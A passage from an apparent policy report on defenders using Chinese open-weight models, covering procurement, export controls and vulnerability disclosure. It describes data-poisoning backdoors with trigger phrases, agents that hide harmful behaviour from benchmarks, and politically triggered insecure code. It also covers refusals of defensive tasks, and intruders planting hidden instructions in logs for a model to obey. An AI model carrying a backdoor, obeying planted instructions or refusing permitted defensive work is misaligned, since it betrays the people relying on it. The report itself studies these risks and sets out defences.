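*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found otherwise. The researchers, from Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, so that a poisoned model would write normally until given the phrase and then produce nonsense.

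The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers trained finished models further.

Producing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than hiding an intruder's tracks. The researchers did not test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that developers do before release, and in a related experiment, more training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. Frontier models are also much larger than 13 billion parameters. The study shows that poisoning may be easier than people thought, but not that 250 web pages could corrupt a model like GLM-5.2 or Claude in a way that would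 help an attacker.

A Chinese agency could publish web pages for American companies to collect as training data, which makes a model's country of origin a less reliable guide to whether a defender can trust it. Ordinary Chinese propaganda already reaches American models. Osmonbekov (2026), writing in Fortune, describes a study in Nature that found Chinese state media in training data and evidence that it influences what models say about China. GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English.

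Still, a developer can plant a backdoor far more easily than an outsider can, because it controls all the training. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) showed that a publisher can release an open-weight agent with a harmful hidden behaviour that standard benchmarks do not reveal.

### Political words and insecure code

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) looked for something like a trigger in a real Chinese model. The American security company ran the published weights of DeepSeek-R1 itself, so any effect it found would also be present in a defender's private copy. It gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied an irrelevant phrase describing the customer. It ran each task five times with each of 121 variations, producing 30,250 answers. Another AI model graded the answers for security. On a sample of 85 that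 a person had also graded, its judgements of which code was vulnerable were 91% accurate.

DeepSeek's answers had serious vulnerabilities 19% of the time when the request had no added phrase, and 27.2% of the time when it said the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet. Each variation had 250 answers, so about 68 were insecure in the Tibet case, compared with about 48 at the 19% rate. CrowdStrike also found significant increases for mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. Chance is a poor explanation for that pattern, though it might conceivably produce a single gap of 20 among so many variations. DeepSeek refused 45% of the requests involving Falun Gong, sometimes after planning a complete answer.

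CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow the Communist Party's values led it to associate these words with bad things, and that this association made the code it wrote less secure.

Researchers tried to reproduce CrowdStrike's result and failed (gersonkroiz, *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*). They caution that CrowdStrike had left out details of its method and that they themselves had no security background. Their grader also judged about 85% of DeepSeek's code insecure before they added any political words, which left little room for the code to get worse. Their failure casts some doubt on the original result but doesn't justify rejecting it.

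Booz Allen's *What’s in America’s Code?* (2026), published in May, ran fewer trials than the previous study but compared models from four Chinese companies with Claude Opus 4.6. In some trials, it told the models that they were working for a US government agency. In those trials, the score for vulnerabilities rose by 130% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, 20% for MiniMax M2.5 and 5% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. It did not change for Kimi K2.5 and fell by 18% for Claude. Kimi wrote the most secure code of the five models, so avoiding every Chinese model because of this study would rule out the one that did best.

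Booz Allen calls the results a snapshot from a single experiment and says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally. It is a defence contractor, and Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* points out that it sells AI evaluation. Fox News asked outside experts about the study. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London said the evidence did not support its stronger claims, partly because real officials would be unlikely to name their employer in a prompt. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher, found the study credible but thought deliberate sabotage implausible. On Olejnik's point about prompts, he said an AI agent may learn who its user is from the files it reads. An intrusion log would usually contain this information too.

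A Booz Allen representative told Fox News that its team had used the Chinese models online, although its report mentions both online and local copies. Heim said online versions may be more biased, so Booz Allen's study is weaker evidence about private copies than CrowdStrike's. Both studies measured how well models write new software, and a model that does this badly might still read logs well.

The refusals Booz Allen recorded may matter more to investigators. One task was to build a tool that detects Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, on American infrastructure, and a matching task concerned a Russian group. Booz Allen's chart shows that DeepSeek refused 8% of the China-related tasks, Kimi 32%, Qwen 54% and MiniMax 80%, compared with 2% for Claude. Booz Allen therefore cannot be quite right when it writes in its technical appendix that the Chinese models always refused the versions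 involving China and accepted those involving Russia. Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model because American ones refused its work, but Chinese models could refuse to help an investigator pursuing Chinese state hackers.

### Has anyone found a backdoor in a Chinese model?

As of December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a deliberate backdoor in a released Chinese model. This is weak evidence that none exists, because a well-made backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears, and testers cannot try every possible phrase. A government with a backdoor would also have good reason to save it for a crisis.

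Researchers have developed methods of searching a model for backdoors. In February, Microsoft (2026) published research towards a scanner that examines open-weight models for signs of a backdoor without needing to know the trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models that researchers had poisoned and flagged none of 13 clean ones. But none of these models had more than 14 billion parameters, and the scanner may miss triggers that vary or depend on context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes another method, which produced phrases close to the trigger of a known backdoor, but none of the phrases activated the backdoor. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

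A Chinese company would also take a considerable risk by planting a backdoor. It cannot withdraw published weights, so researchers can keep examining them with better tools for years, and one confirmed backdoor could ruin its business abroad. This makes a backdoor in a popular model less likely, but a state that wanted one badly enough could ignore the company's interests.

### American models from the other side

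For a bank in Brazil, the United States and China are both foreign powers, and the American models it can use mostly run on servers the bank doesn't control. An American provider can read any intrusion log the bank sends it. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a warrant can obtain data from an American provider even if the data is stored abroad. The provider may also refuse to examine malicious code, and the US government can order it to end the bank's access, as happened to foreign users in June.

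The bank cannot check a hosted American model for a backdoor either. AI News explains that Microsoft's scanner needs access to the weights, so customers cannot use it on a hosted model. A provider can also change a hosted model after the bank has tested it.

| Risk | Chinese open-weight model on the bank's own machines | American hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Data sent abroad | Removed | Present |
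| Sudden loss of access | Removed for a copy already held | Present |
| Hidden backdoor | Possible, and the bank can scan for one | Possible, and the bank cannot scan for one |
| Obeying planted instructions | Present | Present, but rarer in CAISI's tests |

The bank may still prefer the American model because it is more capable, its provider can fix faults, and the bank may trust American courts more than Chinese ones. American companies, like Chinese ones, also have a commercial reputation to protect. But the bank would be relying on its opinion of a company and a government, and it cannot test that opinion as it can test a model. Governments are not reassured by such opinions, and TNW's *China and the US are now warning against each other’s AI* describes official suspicion in both Washington and Beijing. Booz Allen notes that no American frontier model has the approval it would need to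 operate legally in China.

### Using a model without trusting it

A defender can get useful work from a model without knowing whether it has a backdoor. The simplest precaution is to isolate the model by running it on a machine with no connection to the internet or the rest of the defender's network, and to give the model a copy of the evidence. Even if a backdoor caused the model to try to send passwords to Beijing, the machine would have no way to send them.

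An isolated model can still give a wrong answer, so it also needs limited permissions. It can read the log and recommend closing an account, but a person should close it. If a team lets the model run commands, a separate program can check each one first. Pallakonda and colleagues caught the hidden behaviour in their agents this way. The model's own summary of its actions cannot replace this check, because a planted instruction or a backdoor can change the summary too.

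A second model can check the first model's findings. If a log contains 200 malicious actions and the first model misses 20, a second model that also misses 10% but makes unrelated mistakes would miss only about two of those 20. If both models make the same mistakes, the second would miss all 20. A model from a different developer is therefore a better choice than a newer version of the same one, and an American open-weight model would work if the hosted ones refuse. The second model should read the original log, not just the first model's report, and a person has to settle any disagreements.

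The team should test the model before an incident, using the log of an old intrusion whose details it already knows. It can plant instructions in the log and see whether the model obeys them. CrowdStrike advises companies to test models in the setting where they will use them, because general benchmarks are not enough. For an incident responder, that means running the test with the organisation's real name in the log, then with an invented name, and comparing the results. If the organisation expects attacks from Chinese state hackers, the test should include such an attack.

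The team should run each test more than once, because the same model can give a good answer one time and a bad one the next. Booz Allen repeated its most important tests up to 15 times. If a model makes a serious mistake in one run out of ten, a single run has a 90% chance of missing it, and 15 independent runs have about a 21% chance of all missing it. The team should then keep the exact files it tested, since a new version, or a compressed copy from another company, may behave differently.

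## What could cut off the supply of Chinese open-weight models?

A security team that has tested a Chinese model and saved the files can keep using it as long as it has the hardware. But better models will soon come out, and the team may not be able to get them. The United States could stop its companies from using Chinese models, China could stop its companies from publishing them, or Chinese developers could run short of the chips they need to build new models. By early December 2026 neither government had imposed a ban, though both had taken steps that could lead to one.

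### Proposals in Washington

In July 2026 the Trump administration was looking for ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models without banning them. The options included limits on government purchasing and cyber security warnings, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarises Axios reporting. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also said that month the administration could sanction Chinese companies that had copied American models through distillation.

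By November, officials at the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing whether to make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that the plan would cover companies such as Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. It was unclear whether the plan had much support inside the administration.

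Commerce had also considered adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List. Companies need a licence to export American technology to a listed firm, but that is different from downloading the firm's free model, so *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* overstates the effect when it describes listing as a way to block American access to the developers' technology. Z.ai is already on the list under its Chinese name, Zhipu, and Hugging Face used its GLM-5.2 model anyway. A listing could still slow a developer down by making American chips harder to buy. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the government had listed nobody over distillation.

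Some of the strongest pressure comes from Congress. On 20 November the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House select committee on China published the results of a joint investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. The committees' chairmen compare these models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen expect AI models to be harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without telling customers where it came from.

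The comparison is useful when a Chinese model is hidden inside another product, since a hospital may not know that its security software contains one. It fits less well for a team that runs the model itself, which would have to choose a substitute and repeat its tests. That would be inconvenient, but much less work than replacing the equipment on thousands of phone masts.

The committees' first recommendation is to build an American alternative, and they concede that the United States lacks a competitive one at the price and performance customers want. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill with a similar aim, which would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Neither proposal would stop a security team from using GLM or Kimi.

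Technology companies have lobbied hard against restrictions. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter published by the chipmaker Nvidia, argues that open models let customers control their own data and avoid depending on one provider. The letter asks Washington to avoid "broad or premature restrictions", and ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* counts 77 companies and organisations that signed it. Many of them would lose business under a ban. But at least one signatory, CrowdStrike, opposed broad restrictions even though its own researchers had found that DeepSeek's model wrote less secure code when prompts contained certain political words.

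Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, but argues that developers of open and hosted models alike should be required to reduce foreseeable risks. Such a requirement would be easier to apply to an American company than to one in Beijing that has already published its weights.

### What a ban could reach

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work, though "only at the right chokepoints". In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could carry it out.

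How much of the supply the US government could cut off depends largely on whom it can give orders to. It could order American websites to stop distributing Chinese weights. The most important of these is Hugging Face, which would have to take down GLM-5.2, a model it needed to investigate an attack. The government could also order American cloud companies to stop running the models for customers. This would affect many businesses, since even a large company may not want to buy the hardware to run them itself. Airbnb, for example, says it uses Chinese models only through approved American service providers.

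An American ban on using the models would be much harder to enforce against private copies. The government would have to find out that a copy exists, and someone may have modified and renamed it. Even if every American website removed the files, people could download them from a website abroad. Banks and hospitals would mostly obey the ban because they have auditors and regulators, but criminals who already break into computers illegally would ignore it. The ban would therefore take the models from defenders much more reliably than from attackers.

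The House committees warn that an intruder breached several large South Korean financial institutions in late September and early October, reportedly using a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This is good evidence that open models help criminals, but a rule against American companies using DeepSeek would not have taken the model away from that intruder.

The disclosure plan would do less harm, though it could help intruders. If it covered the models used by a company's security team as well as those used in customer service, intruders would learn which model is likely to read their code. They could then write hidden instructions for that model and test them on their own copy of it before the attack. Officials could avoid this by letting companies report security tools privately.

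If Washington imposed a ban, it could exempt incident response on isolated machines. The Wassenaar negotiators eventually made a similar exemption for defensive work. An exemption written in advance would be much more useful than one that defenders had to apply for, since the entire intrusion at Hugging Face lasted less than five days.

### Xi's speech on openness and control

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that the Chinese government wants both openness and control and has not yet decided how to balance them. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping said that "we must" encourage "open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers took the speech as a sign that China would keep publishing its models whatever the risks. Webster thinks they paid too much attention to one line. Xi's next point was about ensuring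 "security and controllability", and he ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. Webster also notes that Xi had linked development and security in much the same way in 2014.

Chinese officials can stop a Chinese company from publishing weights. They allowed the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so Webster infers that they found the risks acceptable. He doubts that fear of dissidents using the models would change their minds, because the best models need expensive hardware to run at full capacity and the state already monitors online communication closely enough to trace most attempts to organise.

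Webster thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is a more likely reason for a crackdown. When he wrote in August, British and American testers had found Chinese models well behind the best American ones at hacking. AISI has since found Kimi K3.1 Pro about as good as Claude Mythos 5 on simulated networks, so the earlier gap is less reassuring. Mark Witzke, who researches technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen that China might decide, as the United States had, that such models were too dangerous to release (Shen, 2026, *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy*).

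### China's draft export controls

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, which would restrict some exports and prohibit others. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the prohibited items include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence or critical information systems. Few foreign security teams would expect to be able to download these prohibited technologies.

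According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), China's draft export rules cover the deployment abroad of AI models that contain restricted technology. They exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers, and offer simplified licensing for other open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable, and that one aim of the rules was to prevent the misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software by themselves.

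The exemption for published work protects the models that defenders already have. It is less clear how much it protects new models, because their weights are not public until release. If a new model contains restricted technology, its developer may need one of the simplified licences before releasing it, and the government could refuse or delay the licence. A six-month delay could leave foreign defenders with a much older model, though a two-day delay would hardly affect them.

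The draft also exempts access over the internet, through websites, apps and programming interfaces. This would let Chinese companies serve foreign customers while keeping their weights in China. It would not help an incident responder like Hugging Face, which needed a model it could run privately.

The consultation closed on 15 November, and China had not announced a final list by early December, but exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day the draft came out. *What is the "Chinese AI ban" about?* (2026), a commentary republished by Shangyou News, says DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration by 22 October. The commentary comes from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, which has an interest in making the process look easy. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, when the rule was already in force, which is better evidence that registration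 has not stopped open-weight releases.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is less sure that this will continue. Its October paper, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, treats the draft as a signal of a potential shift in Beijing's policy. The evidence so far is a draft with generous exemptions and a July Reuters report that officials had discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. That does not show that Beijing has decided to cut off the supply, but Beijing now has most of a legal mechanism for doing so. A country that has built its national AI projects on Chinese weights would be sensible to plan for the possibility.

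Chinese companies might also choose to restrict access to their models. Publishing weights has brought them attention, investors and skilled staff, and it helps them sell related services. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares the strategy to Huawei's, in which customers buy a cheap product and come to depend on everything sold around it. The House committees report that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A developer with enough paying customers may see less reason to give its best model away. It could change the terms for its next model, but a team that already has GLM-5.2 could keep using it under its current licence, which lets anyone use it.

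### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai tried a mild form of restriction in August, when it announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. During that time, selected security partners could use it in controlled environments while Z.ai tested and strengthened its safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports Z.ai's claim that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the Linux kernel and widely used VMware and Apache software. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

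Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model's ability to exploit them rose more than the company intended. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for well-protected software, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2. A company planning an ordinary release could therefore find out late in training that its government may not want the model published.

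Two weeks is a short time for repairs compared with the usual 90 days, but the delay did other defenders very little harm. A longer delay would give the partners more time, but teams without access would have to keep using an older model while they waited. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned in August that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, so he had a commercial interest in saying this, but the later rise in attacks using cheap open models suggests that his concern was reasonable.

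### Fewer chips and slower releases

Chinese developers have partly got around American chip controls by renting chips in data centres abroad. The licence rule that took effect on 19 November, which CNAS describes as a response to this practice, could cut off much of their access to these rented chips.

If the rule works, Chinese developers will have fewer chips for training and experiments, so they will probably take longer to produce each model. In November The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to these data centres entirely. Losing all access is close to a worst case, because the rule requires licences and the government may grant some.

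If open-weight models were released less often, defenders who rely on them would fall further behind the best hosted models. Suppose each new open-weight model is three months behind the best hosted model at release, about the gap Raschka measured for Kimi in December, and hosted models keep improving at a steady rate. A defender who relies on one developer that releases a model every six months would be three months behind just after a release and nine months behind just before the next, or six months on average. If the releases were a year apart, the average would rise to nine months.

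Defenders can also switch between developers. If *n* equally good developers each release a model every *T* months, with all releases evenly spaced, the average lag is 3 + *T*/(2*n*) months.

| Number of developers | Average lag if each releases every 6 months | Average lag if each releases every 12 months |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 6 months | 9 months |
| 3 | 4 months | 5 months |

With three developers, halving the number of releases sets the defender back by only about a month on average. The real delay would probably be longer, because developers are not equally good and do not take turns releasing models. A chip shortage could also make each new model weaker. If models came out five months behind instead of three, every figure in the table would rise by two months.

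Chip controls have not so far stopped Chinese companies from developing good models. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit these companies' computing power, but points out that developers can also improve models through better algorithms and designs. Z.ai improved on GLM-5.2 without a new base model, producing GLM-5.3 entirely through further training. But further training still needs chips, and a company with more of them can try more ideas.

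Chinese developers may also find it harder to make up for the shortage by distilling other companies' models. Zhou reports that in October Anthropic stopped users from editing their conversation history with Claude, a technique that could help them extract the model's reasoning. If distillation has contributed as much to Chinese models as American officials claim, the change could slow releases too.

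But a chip shortage gives developers one reason to keep publishing weights. Webster points out that a company with few chips struggles to serve its users and train its next model at the same time. If it publishes the weights, other companies can run the model on their own hardware. So American chip controls may delay Chinese models while making their developers more willing to publish the weights.

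### Who gains from a delay?

Criminals who use open-weight models would also have to wait for better ones, which would help defenders who can use the strongest hosted models. In the earlier illustration, selected partners fixed 1,000 flaws a month, so a three-month delay in attackers' tools would let the partners fix another 3,000 before attackers caught up. Anyone who installed those patches would benefit, including people who had never used either kind of model.

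A delay would have more mixed effects on a defender that depends on Chinese open weights, such as a majority Chinese-owned port operator in Europe, which cannot use Claude. The operator would face ordinary criminals whose tools were no newer than its own, and it would receive more patches before those criminals could find the flaws. It would be worse off against a state with private models, because its own tools would get older while the state's kept improving. Chinese intelligence services might also be able to use unpublished Chinese models.

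The effect of a cutoff also depends on the kind of work. GLM-5.2 could sort through Hugging Face's log in July 2026, and a private copy will still be able to do similar work in 2027. An older model is a greater handicap for finding unknown flaws, because a newer one may find flaws that it misses. A delay of a few months would therefore probably hurt software makers without hosted access more than incident responders.

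If Beijing stopped the release of new weights, the effects would be similar but could last much longer. An American ban on use would be the worst of these cutoffs for defenders, because attackers would keep getting the new models.

### American and European substitutes

The best American substitute at the end of 2026 is Amazon's Ergo. Raschka estimated in December that it was about six months behind the leading hosted models, compared with about three for Kimi. A security team that had to give up Kimi would lose roughly three months of progress in general ability. The loss could be larger or smaller in cyber security, where models often rank differently than they do in general ability. Amazon released Ergo less than two weeks after the House committees complained that there was no competitive American model, and the release shows that an American company can narrow the gap if it chooses to.

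However, American companies have not been reliable suppliers. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* suggests that Meta may keep its future frontier models closed, and quotes an assessment that a recent model "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing". Amazon could also keep Ergo's successor closed.

Europe's main candidate is the French company Mistral. Consensus Drift calls it the nearest thing to a frontier-class open-weight developer outside the United States and China, and lists six national AI projects built at least partly on its models, including ones in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland. But the most recent dates from February 2025, and Mistral's models are still less widely used than the Chinese ones, despite European governments' enthusiasm for AI independence. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns that Europe will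 exchange one dependence for another if it adopts Chinese open weights uncritically. Europe would depend on Chinese developers for future versions, but a European bank would depend on them much less for a copy it already holds.

### Should governments pay for open models?

Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority, because otherwise the rest of the world will build on Chinese ones. Hrant Kostanyan makes a similar case for other countries in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). He notes that three providers account for about 88% of American businesses' use of AI models through APIs, and argues that investment in domestic open models would reduce this concentration. Kostanyan works for Reflection, an American developer of open models that would be well placed to receive such investment.

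Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, has argued that open-weight models discourage investment in frontier AI. If anyone can download a nearly equal model for free, a company has less reason to spend billions on a better one. He fears that the state would end up providing AI as public infrastructure. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* replies that Ball misunderstands how markets create value, and recommends a mix of open and hosted models so that defensive tools can spread widely. Events so far support the paper's view, since American companies have kept investing heavily while free Chinese models were only months behind. Ball's objection would be stronger if the government paid for an open model that matched the best hosted ones.

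Security is a harder problem for supporters of public funding. As long as attackers can download Kimi, an equally good American model gives them little they don't already have. Defenders would most need an American substitute if China stopped publishing weights, but that substitute would then also be the best model criminals could download. The US government might then want to restrict it, as it restricted Fable and Mythos in June. An essay in Just Security explains that export controls on an open model would require its developer to check who every user is, which would end the open access that makes it useful.

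A government could reduce this problem by paying for a narrower model. Incident responders mostly need a model that runs on their own machines and can sort logs, decode malicious code and list stolen credentials. It doesn't have to be the best at writing exploits. These skills overlap with exploit writing, as Z.ai found when it trained GLM-5.3 to look for flaws, so the government would have to test how well the model can attack before each release. The model would be of limited use to software makers searching for unknown flaws, but they are the defenders most likely to qualify for a hosted model. It would mainly help teams like Hugging Face's, which had an intruder's log and could not send it to anyone else.

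## What can the United States and China share without helping each other attack?

American and Chinese organisations run much of the same software, such as the Linux kernel, whichever country's AI models they use for defence. When the kernel's maintainers fix a flaw reported by a researcher in Beijing, users in both countries can install the fix. The two countries so already share part of their defence without an agreement between their governments. But information about a flaw also helps attackers, especially if they get it before the fix is available.

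### From private report to public patch

A researcher who finds a serious flaw in the Linux kernel normally tells the maintainers privately. *Security bugs*, in the kernel documentation, calls for details such as the affected versions and recommends reporting privately when in doubt. The maintainers check that the flaw is real and write a fix. Everyone who knows about the flaw usually keeps it secret until the fix is ready, an arrangement called an embargo. The flaw also gets a public number, known as a CVE, so defenders everywhere can refer to it. Companies that package Linux for customers then add the fix to their updates.

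Attackers can use a public fix to find the flaw it repairs. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) therefore recommends that projects keep fixes private until they can ship them, and ship them faster. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but that may still be too slow, since GLM-5.3's fastest attack on Firefox took only 12 hours.

AI also makes embargoes less useful. Stanley (2026), an open-source maintainer, suggested on a security mailing list in April that if one researcher uses a language model to find a flaw, others can probably find it as easily. In that case, secrecy mostly delays the warning to users. But without an embargo, attackers learn of the flaw before there is a patch, including those who would never have looked for it. A few days' embargo may therefore still be worthwhile, even when three months is too long.

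Maintainers may struggle to work that fast. TechSpot (2026) reports that the kernel's maintainers received two or three security reports a week two years ago and now receive five to ten a day. They now fix more than 1,500 flaws in each release, up from about 500, although most are minor or affect obsolete code. In May, Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, called the private security list "almost entirely unmanageable". A Chinese company that wants to help therefore has to send accurate reports, preferably with a fix attached.

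### Z.ai's 2,436 findings

Z.ai opened a public register of flaws on 14 August 2026, when it announced GLM-5.3. Four days later, noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) counted 2,436 findings there. Z.ai rated 1,097 of them critical or high. Only 53 of the 2,436 were public, and the rest were still under embargo.

Z.ai said its GLM models had found these flaws, but the register suggests that people did much of the work. It credits 1,364 findings, or 56%, to the company Clouditera Security, and hundreds more to laboratories at Tsinghua and Nankai universities. These teams may well have used GLM, but noze is right that the total measures the output of a disclosure programme rather than the ability of a model.

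Outsiders could check at most the 53 public findings, about 2% of the total, so the headline figure was Z.ai's own claim, not a count of flaws that maintainers had confirmed. The number of confirmed flaws can be much smaller than the number of initial findings. CyberGym, a test of AI hacking skill, also used AI to look for new flaws and got 759 crashes, in which manual checks found nine distinct zero-days. Z.ai's partners may have filtered their findings more thoroughly before listing them, in which case a much larger share would be real.

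Better evidence that GLM-5.3 can find real flaws comes from Americans. Ament and colleagues needed a second, unpublished flaw to attack the latest versions of Firefox, and GLM-5.3 helped them find one. They reported it to Mozilla, which patched it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. A Chinese model therefore helped make an American browser safer for users in both countries, though one flaw is little evidence about the 2,383.

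Z.ai has also offered maintainers more help. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes OpenVuln, a Z.ai service that scans code for vulnerabilities. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that the company will audit selected open-source projects under the name "Open Source Shield". Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told them that Z.ai seemed to be proposing a Project Glasswing "with Chinese characteristics".

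Other Chinese companies report flaws too. Tencent's *Discovering 33 zero-day vulnerabilities* (2026) lists the Linux kernel among the affected projects and says all 33 flaws had entered disclosure or repair. These companies gain publicity from their reports, as Anthropic does from Glasswing, but American users can use a correct report whatever the motive behind it.

### China's 48-hour rule

Like the maintainers, the Chinese government may hear about these flaws early. Since September 2021, companies doing business in China have had to report vulnerabilities to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering them. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, explains that the rule covers flaws in a company's own products and in products it uses. It also seems to cover flaws that researchers find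 in other companies' code.

The ministry must pass the reports to the police ministry and to China's national incident response centre. The centre runs a database whose partners include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, and a company that has worked for the Chinese military. A flaw reported under the rule can therefore reach state hackers before a patch exists.

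In practice, Chinese teams do report flaws to foreign makers, although Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* describes the rule as forbidding disclosure to foreign entities. But a company can get into trouble for telling the makers first. China's government suspended a partnership with Alibaba for six months, apparently because the company had not promptly told the ministry about a flaw in Log4j, a free program used around the world. Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) says it is unclear whether officials relied on the new rule or on a clause in Alibaba's contract.

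Evidence suggests that the Chinese state uses reported flaws for hacking. Before the rule existed, Moriuchi and Ladd (2017) studied a database run by the Ministry of State Security and concluded that the ministry probably assessed whether serious flaws would be useful in operations before publishing them. In 2022 Microsoft saw Chinese groups using more zero-days and called the new rule a likely cause, though Microsoft had less than a year of data.

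Public reports of flaws in industrial control systems, such as those that run power stations, also fell sharply. One Chinese database published a few hundred a year from 2018 to 2020 but only ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso infer that the ministry was not passing reports on to the makers. One foreign company told them that it reported flaws in its own products as the rule required, but got no reports back from the ministry and received far fewer from Chinese researchers than before.

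None of this evidence links a particular flaw in the 48-hour database to an attack. The database could also help Chinese defenders, since security companies with access could learn to detect an attack before a patch exists. Cary and Del Rosso acknowledge this but could not confirm that the companies have access. Their evidence of a link to attacks is stronger for the security ministry's own database. The 151 companies in the ministry's programme must together supply at least 1,955 vulnerabilities a year, and Cary and Del Rosso think the ministry almost certainly evaluates these for use in attacks.

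If the rule covers the findings on Z.ai's register, the Chinese government may have had a list of more than 2,000 flaws that American users could not yet patch. The embargo would have kept the list from criminals but not from the government. American users are still better off than if Z.ai had told only the government, because the maintainers can start work on fixes. Faster fixes would help users more and give spies less time to use the flaws.

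### What the United States holds back

American agencies keep some flaws secret too. The WannaCry attack of 2017 relied on an exploit that the National Security Agency had developed and then lost control of. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it for intelligence work. The main difference from China is that American law has no general equivalent of the 48-hour rule. An American researcher can report a flaw to the software's maker without telling the government, so the agencies have to learn of flaws in other ways.

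The United States also restricts what its companies can tell China. Linklaters' *US-China Tech* describes a 2022 change to export rules that substantially limits Chinese organisations' access to information about vulnerabilities. Trade restrictions can also reduce the information that China shares with the United States. *Dragon Tails* found that Chinese companies reported significantly fewer flaws after the US government put them on its Entity List.

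Microsoft's experience shows why an American company might hesitate to share details of software flaws with Chinese companies. Its Active Protections Program gives security companies early details of flaws in Microsoft products so that they can protect their customers. At least a dozen Chinese companies belonged to it. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, reports that Microsoft sent members details of a flaw in its SharePoint software three times between 24 June and 7 July 2025. Attacks on SharePoint servers began on 7 July, and Microsoft blamed Chinese state hackers. Claims Journal (2025) reports that the attacks breached more than 400 organisations.

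Microsoft investigated whether a member had leaked the details, but said there were "multiple working theories on the cause". The timing is suspicious, and Microsoft accused a Chinese member of a leak in 2012, but neither fact proves a leak in this case.

Microsoft kept the Chinese members but stopped sending exploit code to companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government. Those companies now get a general description when Microsoft releases the patch, so their customers lose at least 24 hours of early protection. Microsoft's other customers face less risk that a leaked exploit will reach attackers before the patch is released. This compromise seems sensible and did not require a treaty.

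### What would help an attacker least?

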